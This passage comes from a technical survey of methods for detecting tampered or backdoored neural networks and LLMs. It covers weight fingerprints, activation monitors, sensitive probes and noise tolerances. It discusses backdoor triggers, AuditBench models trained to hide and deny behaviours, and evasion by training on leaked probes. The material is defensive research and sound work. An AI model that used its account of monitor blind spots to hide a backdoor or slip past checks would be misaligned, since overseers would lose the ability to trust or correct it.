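| Poisoned reinforcement learning | One type (badnet) | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

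Zhong and Raghunathan say in their summary that the method flags 93 to 100 per cent of triggered completions, but that range leaves out the third row. They attribute that row's result to triggers such as "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appear in ordinary conversations and so widen the normal range. They retrained the model with unusual triggers and describe the result as much better. The share flagged before the answer rose to 52.5 per cent, but the share flagged by the end reached only 69.7 per cent.

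The monitor also did worse on the fully fine-tuned models in an earlier version of the work, which used different training data. It flagged 99, 56 and 73 per cent of completions for the three types of trigger, at a false-alarm rate of around 1 per cent. Zhong and Raghunathan say the old data had made the models incoherent, so they replaced it with cleaner data. That is reasonable, but it means the near-perfect figures depend on how the backdoor was trained.

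They also derive a limit on false alarms. If the calibration set and one new conversation make *n* conversations from the same source, the new one has a 1/*n* chance of being the highest in a given direction and a 1/*n* chance of being the lowest. For *t* directions, this gives

false-alarm rate ≤ 2*t*/*n*

A 32-layer model has 1,160 monitored directions, since the method skips the last three layers. With 45,000 calibration conversations, the limit is about 5 per cent. The measured rates were well below that, probably because a conversation that is unusual in one direction tends to be unusual in many others. The limit depends on future traffic resembling the calibration traffic.

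In one poisoned model, the direction that cleanly separated triggered prompts from the rest had the twelfth-largest singular value in its difference matrix, so the matrix's spectral norm would have measured the strength of some other change. In the fully fine-tuned models, the monitor could detect triggers at training step 100, although the backdoors were not fully developed until around step 250. It seems to detect that training involved the trigger words, whether or not they produce harmful behaviour yet.

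The results were more mixed for models that had undergone unlearning, or training to remove particular knowledge. The monitor flagged 91 per cent of completions about Harry Potter in a model trained to forget him, and 95 per cent of those about harmful content in a second model. In a third, trained to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity, it flagged only 36 per cent.

Singular directions can also help an auditor find out what a model has learned. A preliminary experiment tried this on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as giving only positive feedback to certain users. The models' developers had also trained them not to admit to these behaviours. The experimenters reduced every LoRA update to its largest singular direction, hoping to keep the behaviour but remove the training that concealed it. They then asked each reduced model 15 questions meant to elicit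 a confession, and another AI system read the answers and made ten guesses at the behaviour.

The guesses included a correct one in 85 to 98 per cent of cases when the model had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but in only 18 to 38 per cent when it had learned from example conversations. The document-trained models had admitted to the behaviour much more often even before they were trained to conceal it, so the method may work mainly on models that can describe their own behaviour. In a model with 52 planted biases, the method found none when it used one direction per matrix and three when it used two or three directions.

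### Baselines and labelled examples

Only some of these experiments compare a copy with its baseline, as a weight fingerprint does. The others train a classifier on labelled models and apply it to new ones.

| Method | Needs the baseline's weights? | Needs labelled backdoored models? | What it examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier of Huster and colleagues | No, but they help with fine-tuned models | Yes | A whole model |
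| LoRA detectors of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, Lelle and Pitzalis and colleagues, and *PEFTGuard* | No, since the adapter is already the difference | Yes | An adapter |
| Monitoring in *Watch the Weights* | Yes | No, but needs ordinary traffic | Each input as the model runs |
| Reduction to the largest singular direction | Yes, unless the change is a separate adapter | No | A model's hidden behaviour |

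Zhong and Raghunathan also tried their monitor without a baseline, taking the singular directions of the fine-tuned weights themselves. Detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others.

A user with one suspicious copy and its pinned original usually has no labelled collection. The two methods in the table that suit this user both examine the directions of ΔW and require running the model. None of these experiments used a single baseline to measure how many backdoored copies a tolerance on the norm or singular values of ΔW would catch and how many honest fine-tunes it would flag.

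## Reference probes: comparing outputs on fixed inputs

Unlike weight statistics, reference probes can work when the checker sees only a model's outputs. How small a change the probes can detect depends on the checker's choice of inputs and on what the checker records from each probe.

### What to record

The smallest useful record is the model's top prediction, which is the label an image classifier assigns or the token a language model gives the highest probability. A fuller record is the whole probability distribution over possible next tokens. A checker with access to the running model can also record its activations.

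Two common measures of the distance between probability distributions are

KL divergence = *p*₁ ln(*p*₁/*q*₁) + *p*₂ ln(*p*₂/*q*₂) + …

Hellinger distance = √(1 − (√(*p*₁*q*₁) + √(*p*₂*q*₂) + …))

Suppose a model can choose from only three tokens. The table compares the baseline with a copy with slightly edited weights, and with an unedited copy behind a filter that removes the least likely token and rescales the probabilities of the other two. The baseline gives the tokens probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, and each copy gives them *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃.

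| Model | Probabilities | Most likely token | KL divergence | Hellinger distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.80, 0.16, 0.04 | First | 0 | 0 |
| Edited weights | 0.70, 0.22, 0.08 | First | 0.028 | 0.087 |
| Filtered outputs | 0.833, 0.167, 0 | First | Infinite | 0.142 |

Both changes show clearly in a record of the distribution, but not in a record of only the most likely token. The KL divergence becomes infinite if the copy gives zero probability to any token that the baseline could produce, however rare. The Hellinger distance lies between 0 and 1, so it is easier to use when a filter may be involved.

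Activations can show changes that don't reach the output. Many networks contain units that output zero whenever their input is negative. If an edit moves such a unit's input from −2 to −1 on every probe, the unit still outputs zero and the later layers receive the same numbers as before. A record of the unit's input would show the edit, which might change the network's output on some other input that pushes the unit above zero.

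### How many random probes a change requires

Suppose a change alters the recorded result on a share *p* of inputs. A random probe misses the change with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent probes all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Therefore

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Share of inputs affected | Chance of detection with 1,000 probes | Probes for a 99 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
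| 1 per cent | 99.996 per cent | 459 |
| 0.1 per cent | 63 per cent | 4,603 |
| One in a billion | One in a million | 4.6 billion |

A thousand random probes will almost certainly detect a change that affects one input in a hundred, but they have only about a one-in-a-million chance of detecting a backdoor that affects one input in a billion. Doubling the number of probes raises that chance to only two in a million. If the trigger is an odd phrase, no realistic number of random probes is likely to include it.

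The formula assumes that the probes are independent, so similar probes cover less than it predicts. The value of *p* also depends on where the probes come from, because it is the share of affected inputs in that source. A change that affects one per cent of medical questions may affect almost no questions about cooking.

Installing a backdoor often changes a model's outputs on ordinary inputs too. *TamperNN* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) examined two backdoored versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits. Accuracy fell only from 93.97 per cent to 93.40 in one version and 93.69 in the other, but about 5 per cent of ordinary test images received a different label. Most of these changes don't show up in accuracy, because some wrong answers become right and others become different wrong answers. A probe counts every change because it compares the copy's output with the baseline's,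 not with the correct answer. With *p* at 5.2 per cent, ten ordinary images would have a 42 per cent chance of revealing the change, and 100 images a 99.5 per cent chance.

Recording full probability distributions can reveal still more, because training a model to react to a trigger may slightly shift its probabilities on inputs without the trigger. In this case, *p* is the share of inputs on which the shift exceeds the tolerance, which can be close to 100 per cent even if the model's choices never change. The tolerance can't be zero because numerical results can vary slightly between runs. Some backdoors are provably undetectable with any feasible set of queries, so a clean result doesn't rule out a backdoor.

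### Probes designed to be sensitive

A checker can learn more from each probe by designing it so that small changes in the weights alter the model's output. *VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) proposed such probes for customers who upload a model to a cloud service. A hash doesn't help these customers, because a dishonest provider can report the right hash while running a different model. The provider has a motive to substitute a compressed model, since compression can shrink one well-known image classifier 49-fold while reducing its accuracy by only 0.33 per cent.

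They call their probes sensitive samples. The customer starts with an ordinary input and alters it slightly to increase

sensitivity = Frobenius norm of the derivative of the output with respect to the weights

A large derivative means that a small change in the weights changes the output a lot. From many inputs with large derivatives, the customer selects a few that together activate as many of the network's units as possible, since a probe can't reveal a change in a unit it leaves inactive. The altered inputs still look ordinary, so a provider can't easily recognise the test and answer it with the original model.

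The attacks included backdoors, compression, and training that makes a model misclassify chosen inputs. In the 2018 version, the method detected over 99 per cent of the modifications with fewer than ten queries. In the published version, *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2019), the figure rose to over 99.95 per cent, with no false alarms. The lack of false alarms is to be expected if a model always gives the same output for the same input, because an unmodified copy then can't fail the test.

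Le Merrer and Trédan tried three other designs on three small digit classifiers:

- **GRID** uses images of random black and white pixels. Training keeps a model accurate on realistic images but puts little constraint on how it classifies noise, so its answers there change easily.
- **WGHT** adds a small random number to every weight and keeps the test images whose labels change.
- **BADV** alters test images just enough to push them across the boundary between two classes.

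They compared these with ordinary test images on models they had quantised, fine-tuned, compressed by setting small weights to zero, or watermarked (given a hidden mark of ownership). Fewer than 2 per cent of the ordinary images received a different label after modification, and 100 of them failed to reveal some of the quantised models. BADV was the best design on average. On one network, 79 per cent of its probes changed label after compression and 86 per cent after watermarking. GRID did well on the backdoored digit classifier, where about 45 per cent of its probes changed label. At that rate, ten probes have an over 99 per cent chance of revealing the backdoor, compared with 42 per cent for ten ordinary images.

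The designs still missed very small changes. When Le Merrer and Trédan set only the weights below 0.004 to zero, 100 WGHT probes didn't detect the modification. It changed the model's accuracy by 0.02 percentage points, equivalent to two of the 10,000 test images.

### Probes where several classes meet

Later designs use probes close to the boundaries between several classes. *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called IBSF, which alters an ordinary image, within a limit that keeps the change almost invisible, until the model gives *K* classes nearly equal probabilities. Tiny differences then determine the label, so even a small edit to the weights is likely to change it. The checker needs only that label, which is all that many services return.

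IBSF finds such a point by maximising the entropy of the *K* probabilities. If modifications push the class boundaries in every direction equally often, the expected sensitivity of a probe equals this entropy, which is ln *K* when the probabilities are equal. That value rises from 0.69 for two classes to 2.30 for ten. Real modifications may not push the boundaries so evenly, but the experiments agree with the prediction that more classes are better.

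Bai's team tested classifiers for three image collections against six kinds of modification: two backdoor attacks, compression, bit flips, and two kinds of training that damage the model's answers on selected images. They made ten modified models of each kind and tested each model 100 times with probes drawn from a pool of 1,000. Modifications aimed at individual images were the hardest to detect because they changed the weights least. For a targeted attack on a classifier of small photographs, one probe detected 35.7 per cent of modified models when it lay between two classes and 65.2 per cent when it lay between ten. Five probes detected every modification in the study when *K* was large enough.

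*SDBF* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2025), from an overlapping group, also considers how steeply the model's probabilities change near the boundary. It places probes where the outputs are especially sensitive to the weights and spreads them over different parts of the boundary, combining the boundary approach with the derivatives behind sensitive samples. The tests covered fine-tuning, backdoors, unlearning, quantisation, pruning, bit flips and replacement with a different architecture. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, one SDBF probe between ten classes detected light fine-tuning of the last layer 91.4 per cent of the time, compared with 88.7 for IBSF and 35.4 for sensitive samples. Most of the progress since 2019 therefore came from moving probes to boundaries where many classes meet, and considering steepness added a little more.

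Probes lose their value if an attacker obtains them. When the IBSF researchers trained a modified model to keep its original labels on 1,000 leaked probes, detection with those probes fell to zero. Detection with fresh probes, made from different images, fell by only about 10 per cent. A checker should therefore keep a large pool of secret probes and avoid relying on any that an untrusted provider has already seen.

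### Language models with random outputs

These methods assume that an unmodified model always gives the same answer. Language-model services usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same question can produce different answers from unchanged weights. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ESF*, adapted sensitive probes to this case. (ESF stands for Efficient Sensitive Fingerprinting.) The method has four steps:

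1. Adjust the tokens of an input to make the model's internal state just before the last layer as large as possible. If the last layer multiplies a state *h* by a matrix W, changing W by ΔW changes the result by ΔW*h*, which grows in proportion to *h*.
2. Record the 50 tokens that the baseline rates most likely to come first in its answer.
3. Choose a group of probes whose internal states are far apart, so that they respond to different changes.
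4. Send the probes to the suspect model and raise an alarm if any answer begins with a token outside that probe's list.

They tested five open models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, making ten copies of each model for each kind of modification. The modifications included clean fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, the same fine-tuning with a backdoor in a tenth of the examples, and 4-bit or 8-bit quantisation. The table shows how often a single probe detected four of these changes.

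| Model | Clean LoRA fine-tune | Backdoored LoRA fine-tune | 4-bit copy | 8-bit copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 69.4% | 75.0% | 81.2% | 63.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 56.2% | 80.2% | 73.0% | 43.4% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 65.6% | 66.0% | 70.8% | 66.2% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 80.0% | 86.6% | 71.2% | 53.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.2% | 62.8% | 55.6% | 49.6% |

With five probes, the detection rate was at least 99.2 per cent for every model and modification. But clean fine-tunes triggered alarms almost as often as backdoored ones, and quantisation by an honest provider would trigger them too. ESF works like a hash check for models that the checker can't read. It suits a customer whose provider promised to run the exact model the customer uploaded, but it can't show whether an expected change is safe.

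Choosing varied probes greatly improved detection. For a backdoor in the last three layers of the smallest Qwen model, one probe had a detection rate of 47.6 per cent. Two independent probes at that rate would detect 1 − 0.524², or 72.5 per cent. Two randomly chosen ESF probes detected only 61.6 per cent, presumably because they often missed the same modified models, but two probes chosen to be far apart detected 88.2 per cent. The coverage formula can therefore overestimate or underestimate detection, depending on how the checker selects the probes.

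False alarms depend on the service's settings. There were none when the service picked from at most 50 tokens, because an unmodified model could then produce only tokens on the list. When the service could pick from 100, the false-alarm rate was 11.2 per cent with one probe and, according to the paper, 2.8 per cent with five. The second figure is hard to believe because, if one alarm from any probe is enough, adding probes can only raise the false-alarm rate. Five independent probes would give about 45 per cent.

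A provider could also recognise the probes, because the basic method produces gibberish. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, averaged about 20 for ordinary text and 5.6 million for the probes. When Bai and colleagues required the probes to stay close in meaning to real text, average perplexity fell to 66, but the detection rate also fell, to 27.6 per cent with one probe and 93.4 per cent with five.

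### Comparing an update with simulated honest updates

A developer who fine-tunes a model regularly needs a method that accepts honest updates. Pasini, Kim and Tonella (2026), in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis*, try to measure what honest updates look like. Their method, MIST, uses ordinary test images as probes and records activations instead of labels. ("Spectral" here refers to histograms of activations and has nothing to do with singular values.)

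The developer first simulates an honest update. They split their trusted training data in half, train a model on one half, and fine-tune it on the other. They then run the test images through the model before and after the update. For each predicted class, they make a histogram of each model's values in a late layer and measure the distance between the two histograms. With ten classes, this gives ten distances per update. Pasini and colleagues repeat the simulation 15 times with different splits.

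For a real update, the developer computes the same list of distances, *x*, and compares it with the simulated ones:

D² = (*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ)

Here μ is the average list of distances from the simulations, and Σ is the covariance matrix of those lists, which records how much each distance varies and which ones rise and fall together. With only one class, D, the Mahalanobis distance, is the number of standard deviations from the average. If honest updates produced an average distance of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.02, an update with a distance of 0.16 would be three standard deviations away, giving D² = 9. With several classes, the formula also gives extra weight to unusual combinations, such as one distance rising when it normally falls.

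MIST raises an alarm if D² exceeds a threshold that honest updates should cross only once in 1,000 times, which is about 29.6 for ten classes. This rate depends on honest distances following a normal distribution and on 15 simulations being enough to estimate Σ. Fifteen is a small sample for this, especially for the traffic-sign data, which has 43 classes. Pasini and colleagues use a standard correction for small samples, but it can't replace the missing data.

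They tested the method on four image collections with eight kinds of backdoor. For each collection, they made ten clean updates and ten backdoored updates of each kind.

| Test | Backdoored updates detected | Clean updates flagged | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One update after the trusted model | 286 of 320 | 0 of 40 | 0.95 |
| One further clean update before the test | 297 of 320 | 6 of 40 | 0.89 |

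(The columns in the paper's table for the second test seem to be in the wrong order. The counts here are the ones that fit its accuracy figures and its description of the errors.)

In the first test, MIST did much better than three detectors that search for the trigger, the best of which had an accuracy of 0.75. MIST was perfect on traffic signs but detected only 57 of 80 backdoored updates on CelebA, a celebrity face dataset. The second test is more worrying for regular use because the false-alarm rate rose to 15 per cent, 150 times the intended rate, after just one extra honest update. Pasini and colleagues suggest repeating the simulations when new clean data becomes available.

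MIST needs no labelled collection of backdoored models, an advantage over most weight-based detectors, but it does need the original training data and enough computing power to train the model 15 times. This is practical for the small image classifiers in the study, but hardly anyone could do it for a large language model. A developer might simulate only the fine-tuning stage, though the study didn't test that.

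### Monitoring a remote service

The user of a remote language model usually can't see its activations and may not even see its probabilities, so the checks they can run depend on what the service returns.

Some services return log-probabilities (the logarithms of token probabilities) for the chosen token or a few likely ones. The user can send the same prompts every day and track these numbers. In the three-token example, editing the weights lowered the first token's probability from 0.80 to 0.70, so its log-probability would fall from −0.22 to −0.36. A single request would show this drop, apart from any numerical variation.

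If the service returns only text, the user has to estimate probabilities by asking repeatedly. A user who knows the baseline probability would need roughly 140 answers to detect the same fall four times in five, with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. A user who has only sampled answers from the baseline would need a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of answers could plausibly come from the same distribution. One such test measures the difference between the sets, then shuffles all the answers into two random groups many times and measures the difference each time. It raises an alarm if the real difference is larger than 95 per cent of the shuffled ones. Detecting the fall this way would take about 290 answers from each model.

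The open-source tool *servseal* implements both kinds of comparison. When full distributions are available, it compresses each one to 256 numbers, or about a kilobyte, and estimates the Hellinger distance from the compressed versions. Its developer tested it on GPT-2 at 1,500 positions in 37 texts. In the table, top-token agreement is the share of positions where the most likely token stayed the same.

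| Change | Average Hellinger distance | Top-token agreement | Perplexity (27.83 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0000 | 100% | 27.83 |
| Filter that keeps the top 95% of probability | 0.1537 | 100% | 27.83 |
| Slightly more random sampling (temperature 1.05) | 0.0425 | 100% | 27.83 |
| Weights converted to bfloat16 | 0.0352 | 96.1% | 27.68 |
| Weights converted to 8 bits | 0.1684 | 77.3% | 32.03 |
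| Wrong chat template | 0.9072 | 3.7% | 35.10 |
| Replacement with the smaller DistilGPT-2 | 0.2720 | 62.8% | 44.04 |

If the filter removed exactly 5 per cent of the probability and rescaled the rest, the Hellinger distance would be √(1 − √0.95), or 0.159. The measured average is slightly lower because the filter keeps whole tokens until their total probability reaches 95 per cent, so it usually removes a little less than 5 per cent. The developer says tracking only the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens captures about half of this change.

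Distance alone doesn't identify the cause, because the filter, which leaves the weights untouched, scores almost as high as 8-bit conversion. Agreement on the top token separates these two cases, but the tool puts 8-bit conversion and the DistilGPT-2 replacement in the same category. A rule that allows no changes to the top token would be impractical. In the bfloat16 row, a legitimate conversion changed it at 3.9 per cent of positions, so 100 independent probes would have a 98 per cent chance of containing at least one change.

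For services that return only text, *servseal* requests one token at each position and compares the returned tokens with the stored distributions. The developer simulated this with GPT-2's probabilities, not with a commercial service.

| Sampled tokens | False-alarm rate | Detects the 95% filter | Detects temperature 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 4% | 83% | 88% |
| 5,000 | 5% | 100% | 100% |
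| 15,000 | 2% | 100% | 100% |

Two earlier designs rarely detected the filter. One caught it 10 per cent of the time because it raised an alarm only when samples became less similar to the baseline, while the filter removes unlikely tokens and so makes samples look more typical. The other combined the tokens from all positions and caught it 3 per cent of the time, because a token that is rare in one position may be common in another.

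A user who stored the full distributions could detect the filter with far fewer queries. Without the filter, a little under 5 per cent of sampled tokens should come from the part of the distribution that it removes. The chance of seeing none of these tokens in 100 samples is about 1 per cent, so their absence would be strong evidence that the filter was on. But this test works only for a change that the user already suspects, and the full GPT-2 distributions take up about 200 times as much space as the compressed ones.

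According to its documentation, the tool can't compare models that split text into tokens differently. It also can't determine whether a change made the model better or worse, so it reports a deliberate fine-tune as a major change. The documentation recommends creating the stored record on a CPU, because GPU results may vary between runs. Since the tool can't detect changes that its probes don't reach, the documentation also advises users to add examples of their own traffic. That would help detect changes that affect the user's normal work, but the traffic probably wouldn't contain a rare trigger either.

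## Setting a tolerance and living with false alarms

Fingerprints and probes both reduce a comparison to a number, and someone has to decide how large that number can get before it triggers an alarm. This limit does not distinguish legitimate changes from malicious ones of the same size. If a company accepts a 10 per cent change in a weight matrix because its own conversion tool causes one, it also accepts a 10 per cent change made by an intruder. The tolerance should therefore be no looser than legitimate changes require.

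Legitimate deviations have four common sources: rounding the weights to another number format, quantisation, numerical differences between graphics processors, and authorised fine-tuning. Differences between processors affect only the outputs, so they matter for probes but not for weights read from a file. The other three change the weights.

### The noise floor of a bfloat16 copy

The noise floor is the deviation that honest changes produce on their own. Suppose the baseline stores its weights in a 32-bit format and the publisher releases a copy in bfloat16. The 32-bit format has 23 bits for the digits of a number and bfloat16 has 7, as Yuan, Li and colleagues point out in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (2025). Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 2⁻¹³, or about 0.000122, apart, so rounding moves a weight by at most half of that. *Turning LLM Activations Quantization-Friendly*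 (2025) uses the standard assumption that every error within this range is equally likely, which gives

variance of the error = step² / 12

For a weight of 0.02, the standard deviation of the error is 0.000122/√12, or about 0.000035. Smaller weights have finer steps and larger weights have coarser ones. We can average over the random matrix used earlier, which has 4,096 rows and columns and entries with a standard deviation of 0.02. The typical error is then 0.0000332. If the errors are independent, ΔW is itself a random matrix, with

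Frobenius norm ≈ 0.0000332 × 4,096 ≈ 0.136

spectral norm ≈ 0.0000332 × (√4,096 + √4,096) ≈ 0.0042

Now suppose somebody also added a rank-one edit of strength 0.05 before the conversion. The Frobenius norm of ΔW rises only from 0.136 to √(0.136² + 0.05²), or 0.145. The spectral norm rises from 0.0042 to 0.050, about twelve times the noise floor, because the edit is concentrated in one direction while the rounding error is spread over thousands. The stable rank of ΔW falls from about 1,024 to 8.

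The Frobenius norm could also reveal this edit if the checker could predict the noise exactly. With nearly 17 million independent errors, the noise should vary by only a few hundredths of a per cent, so a rise of 7 per cent would be obvious. But the prediction depends on how the real weights are distributed, so a checker will usually add a margin, and a margin of 10 per cent would hide the edit.

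A checker who can repeat the conversion can require an exact match and doesn't need a tolerance. If the baseline is already in bfloat16, as many published models are, an unmodified copy in the same format has no rounding error.

### The noise floor of a 4-bit copy

Four-bit formats are much coarser. In NVFP4, which NVIDIA's recent processors support, 16 neighbouring weights share a scale factor. Lin and Wan (2026), in *ScaleSweep*, describe the usual procedure, which sets the scale so that the largest weight in the group becomes 6 or −6. Every weight then rounds to the nearest of

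0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4, ±6

If the largest weight in a group is 0.042, the scale is 0.007. A weight of 0.020 becomes 2.86, rounds to 3 and comes back as 0.021. A weight of 0.034 becomes 4.86, rounds to 4 and comes back as 0.028, an error of 18 per cent. (The format also rounds the scale itself, which adds a little more error.)

Averaging over normally distributed weights gives a typical error of about 0.0019, or 9.6 per cent of the weights' standard deviation. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Inference* (2026) converted random normal matrices to HiF4 (the format it proposes), NVFP4 and MXFP4, and found mean squared errors in the ratio 1 : 1.32 : 1.89. The errors of other 4-bit formats can be calculated from this ratio. The table applies these figures to the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. Its last two columns give the largest rank-one edit that would pass if the checker allowed each norm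 to exceed the noise floor by 10 per cent.

| Format of the copy | Frobenius norm of the noise | Spectral norm of the noise | Edit that passes the Frobenius limit | Edit that passes the spectral limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 0.136 | 0.0042 | 0.062 | 0.0033 |
| HiF4 | 6.8 | 0.21 | 3.1 | 0.17 |
| NVFP4 | 7.9 | 0.25 | 3.6 | 0.19 |
| MXFP4 | 9.4 | 0.29 | 4.3 | 0.23 |

A checker can't detect the edit of strength 0.05 in any of the three 4-bit formats, whichever norm it uses. The spectral norm of ΔW is still about 19 times as sensitive as its Frobenius norm. The baseline matrix turns a typical input of length 1 into an output of length 1.28. An edit of strength 3.6 would pass the Frobenius limit for NVFP4, and for inputs along its direction it could add almost three times the usual output length. The spectral limit would restrict the addition to 0.19, or 15 per cent of the usual length.

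This calculation assumes normally distributed weights, but Egiazarian, Panferov and colleagues (2025) found in *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* that the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct have more extreme values than a normal distribution would. They predict that such weights have a smaller average error when the groups are small, so the figure for NVFP4 may be slightly too high.

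The assumption of independent errors is a bigger problem, though it has some support for simple rounding. *LQER* (2024) treats quantisation error as a random matrix and reports that the singular values measured in a layer of OPT-1.3B, an older language model, behaved much as random-matrix theory predicts. But GPTQ, a common quantisation method, chooses its rounding to keep the layer's outputs on sample text close to the original, so its errors depend on one another. Lin and Wan's method tries several scales for each group and keeps the best. Two legitimate tools can therefore produce different noise in the same format, so a checker should measure the noise from the tool the publisher used.

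Quantisation can also shift a stored summary. *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (2026) argues that rounding raises the stable rank of matrices whose singular values fall off steeply, because it adds a little stretching in every direction. A checker should therefore expect a higher stable rank after an honest conversion.

A different approach would base the tolerance on how much a deviation harms the model. *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem* (2024) derives an approximation for small errors:

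perplexity after ≈ perplexity before + α₁*t*₁² + α₂*t*₂² + …

Here *t* is the relative weight change in a layer, and α is a constant that depends on the layer but not on the quantisation method. Doubling the error in a layer therefore quadruples the resulting loss of quality. With measured values of α, a checker could allow more deviation in layers where it does little harm. This would protect the model's average quality, but a backdoor with a rare trigger barely changes perplexity on ordinary text. Even for ordinary errors, *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) warns that the result applies to errors in the weights and doesn't directly cover methods that minimise errors in each layer's output.

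### The same weights on different processors

Two processors can give different answers from identical weights, because computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. One example in the study by Yuan and colleagues adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just large enough to round the total up to 1.0078. Adding them to 1 one at a time leaves the total at 1. A matrix multiplication involves thousands of such additions, and processors vary in how they group them.

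Yuan and colleagues ran four language models under 12 settings, combining two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes (the number of questions processed together). The models always chose the most likely token, so the differences did not come from random sampling. For a seven-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, over 90 per cent of the answers to a set of mathematics problems diverged between settings in bfloat16, compared with 2.2 per cent in 32-bit arithmetic.

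In one run of their example of a divergence, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In another, it gave "know" 46.64 per cent and "have" 46.65 per cent. The Hellinger distance between the two distributions is about 0.02, more than half the average that *servseal* measured on GPT-2 after conversion to bfloat16. The researchers chose this position because the answers split there, so it isn't typical.

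Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, compared three types of NVIDIA GPU using three models and four sets of problems. In bfloat16, 31 to 100 per cent of answers differed between at least two of the GPUs. Even on a single GPU, up to 25 per cent of answers changed between runs, because each question shared its batch with different questions each time.

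They also measured the margin, which is the difference between the log-probabilities of the two most likely tokens. Changing the GPU moved the margin by a median of 0.063 in bfloat16, but by only 0.00002 to 0.00004 with 32-bit arithmetic. A token changes only if this shift is larger than the margin and in the right direction. For small margins, the share of positions with a margin below *x* was roughly ρ*x*, with ρ between 0.06 and 0.17, so

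chance that a token changes ≈ ½ × ρ × shift

With ρ at 0.1 and a shift of 0.063, the chance that a token changes is about 0.3 per cent. If a checker records one token from each of 100 ordinary probes and raises an alarm when any of them changes, moving the model to another type of GPU would cause a false alarm about 27 per cent of the time. The same move would change a 1,000-token answer about 96 per cent of the time. These figures are rough, and the full version of this calculation tended to overestimate the measured divergence by about half.

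Sensitive probes should cause many more false alarms, because those placed where several classes meet are designed to have margins close to zero. On a service that moves requests between different GPUs, even an unmodified model might answer the same probe differently from one request to the next. Before using a probe, the checker would need to measure how often its answer changes on the unmodified model.

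A checker who controls the hardware can lower the noise instead of tolerating it. Yuan and colleagues store weights in 16 bits but compute in 32, which kept divergence below 3.4 per cent. Cooper and colleagues also fix the order of the additions in the layers that multiply by weight matrices. Answers then matched across all three GPUs in 11 of their 12 combinations of model and problem set, and in the twelfth, one token out of 381,426 changed. Users of a remote service can't use either method, so they have to estimate the noise from repeated requests.

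Cooper and colleagues also found a cause of false alarms unrelated to arithmetic. The template for Llama-3.2 inserts the current date into the prompt, so the same test gives the model a different input the next day. In runs spread over two days, this alone changed up to 37.6 per cent of answers. They fixed the date for their reported results, and anyone who records probe outputs should do the same.

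### Authorised fine-tuning

Rounding noise can be roughly calculated, but how far fine-tuning moves the weights depends on what the developer did. DialoGPT's layers had moved 14 to 21 per cent from GPT-2, while a fine-tune on a few thousand examples may move a model far less. A tolerance wide enough for DialoGPT would accept almost any change to the more lightly tuned model. The tolerance should therefore depend on the declared training method, the amount of data and the layers the developer said they would train. All other layers should match the baseline exactly.

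Even a well-chosen limit can't distinguish good training from bad training that changes the model by the same amount, and neither can sensitive probes. For authorised fine-tuning, a tolerance mainly checks whether the developer's description is accurate.

### Changes that leave the model's behaviour intact

Some changes are enormous when measured in the weights but make no difference to what the model computes. Consider two consecutive matrices with a simple function *f* between them that acts on each hidden unit separately. If P is a matrix that reorders the units, then

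W₂ *f*(W₁*x*) = (W₂Pᵀ) *f*(PW₁*x*)

The reordered model has the rows of W₁ and the columns of W₂ in the same new order, so the two changes cancel. If every row of our random matrix moves, the Frobenius norm of ΔW is about √2 × 81.92, or 116, a relative weight change of 141 per cent. Yet each matrix keeps all of its singular values. The probe outputs also stay the same, except perhaps for a tiny numerical difference because the second multiplication adds the same products in a different order.

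Rotations can also change the weights without changing the output when no activation function separates the two matrices. Replacing W₁ by RW₁ and W₂ by W₂Rᵀ leaves their product unchanged for any rotation R. Legitimate tools routinely use rotations. Lin and Wan describe two quantisation methods, QuaRot and SpinQuant, that rotate a model to spread out its extreme values before rounding. Egiazarian and colleagues rotate small blocks of weights before storing them and apply the matching rotation to the activations while the model runs. The stored file therefore works correctly only with software that performs the second rotation.

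Rotating a weight matrix preserves its singular values but can change the kurtosis of its entries. Egiazarian and colleagues found that rotated weights closely follow a normal distribution, although the original weights had heavier tails. A fingerprint that stores kurtosis could therefore raise a false alarm after a harmless rotation, while one that stores only singular values would not.

Tools also move scale factors between layers. SmoothQuant makes some activations smaller and the corresponding weights larger, so that both are easier to round. *OSFP4* (2026) chooses such factors together with the group scales of NVFP4. Moving scale factors can change a fingerprint. For example, suppose W₁ = diag(4, 1) and W₂ = diag(1, 1), and the units between them output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Halving the first row of W₁ and doubling the second gives diag(2,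 2). Doubling the first column of W₂ and halving the second gives diag(2, 0.5). The pair still computes the same function, but the spectral norm of W₁ has fallen from 4 to 2, and its stable rank has risen from 1.06 to 2.

| Change | Difference matrix | Singular values of each matrix | Kurtosis of the entries | Probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering hidden units | Large | Same | Same | No change beyond rounding |
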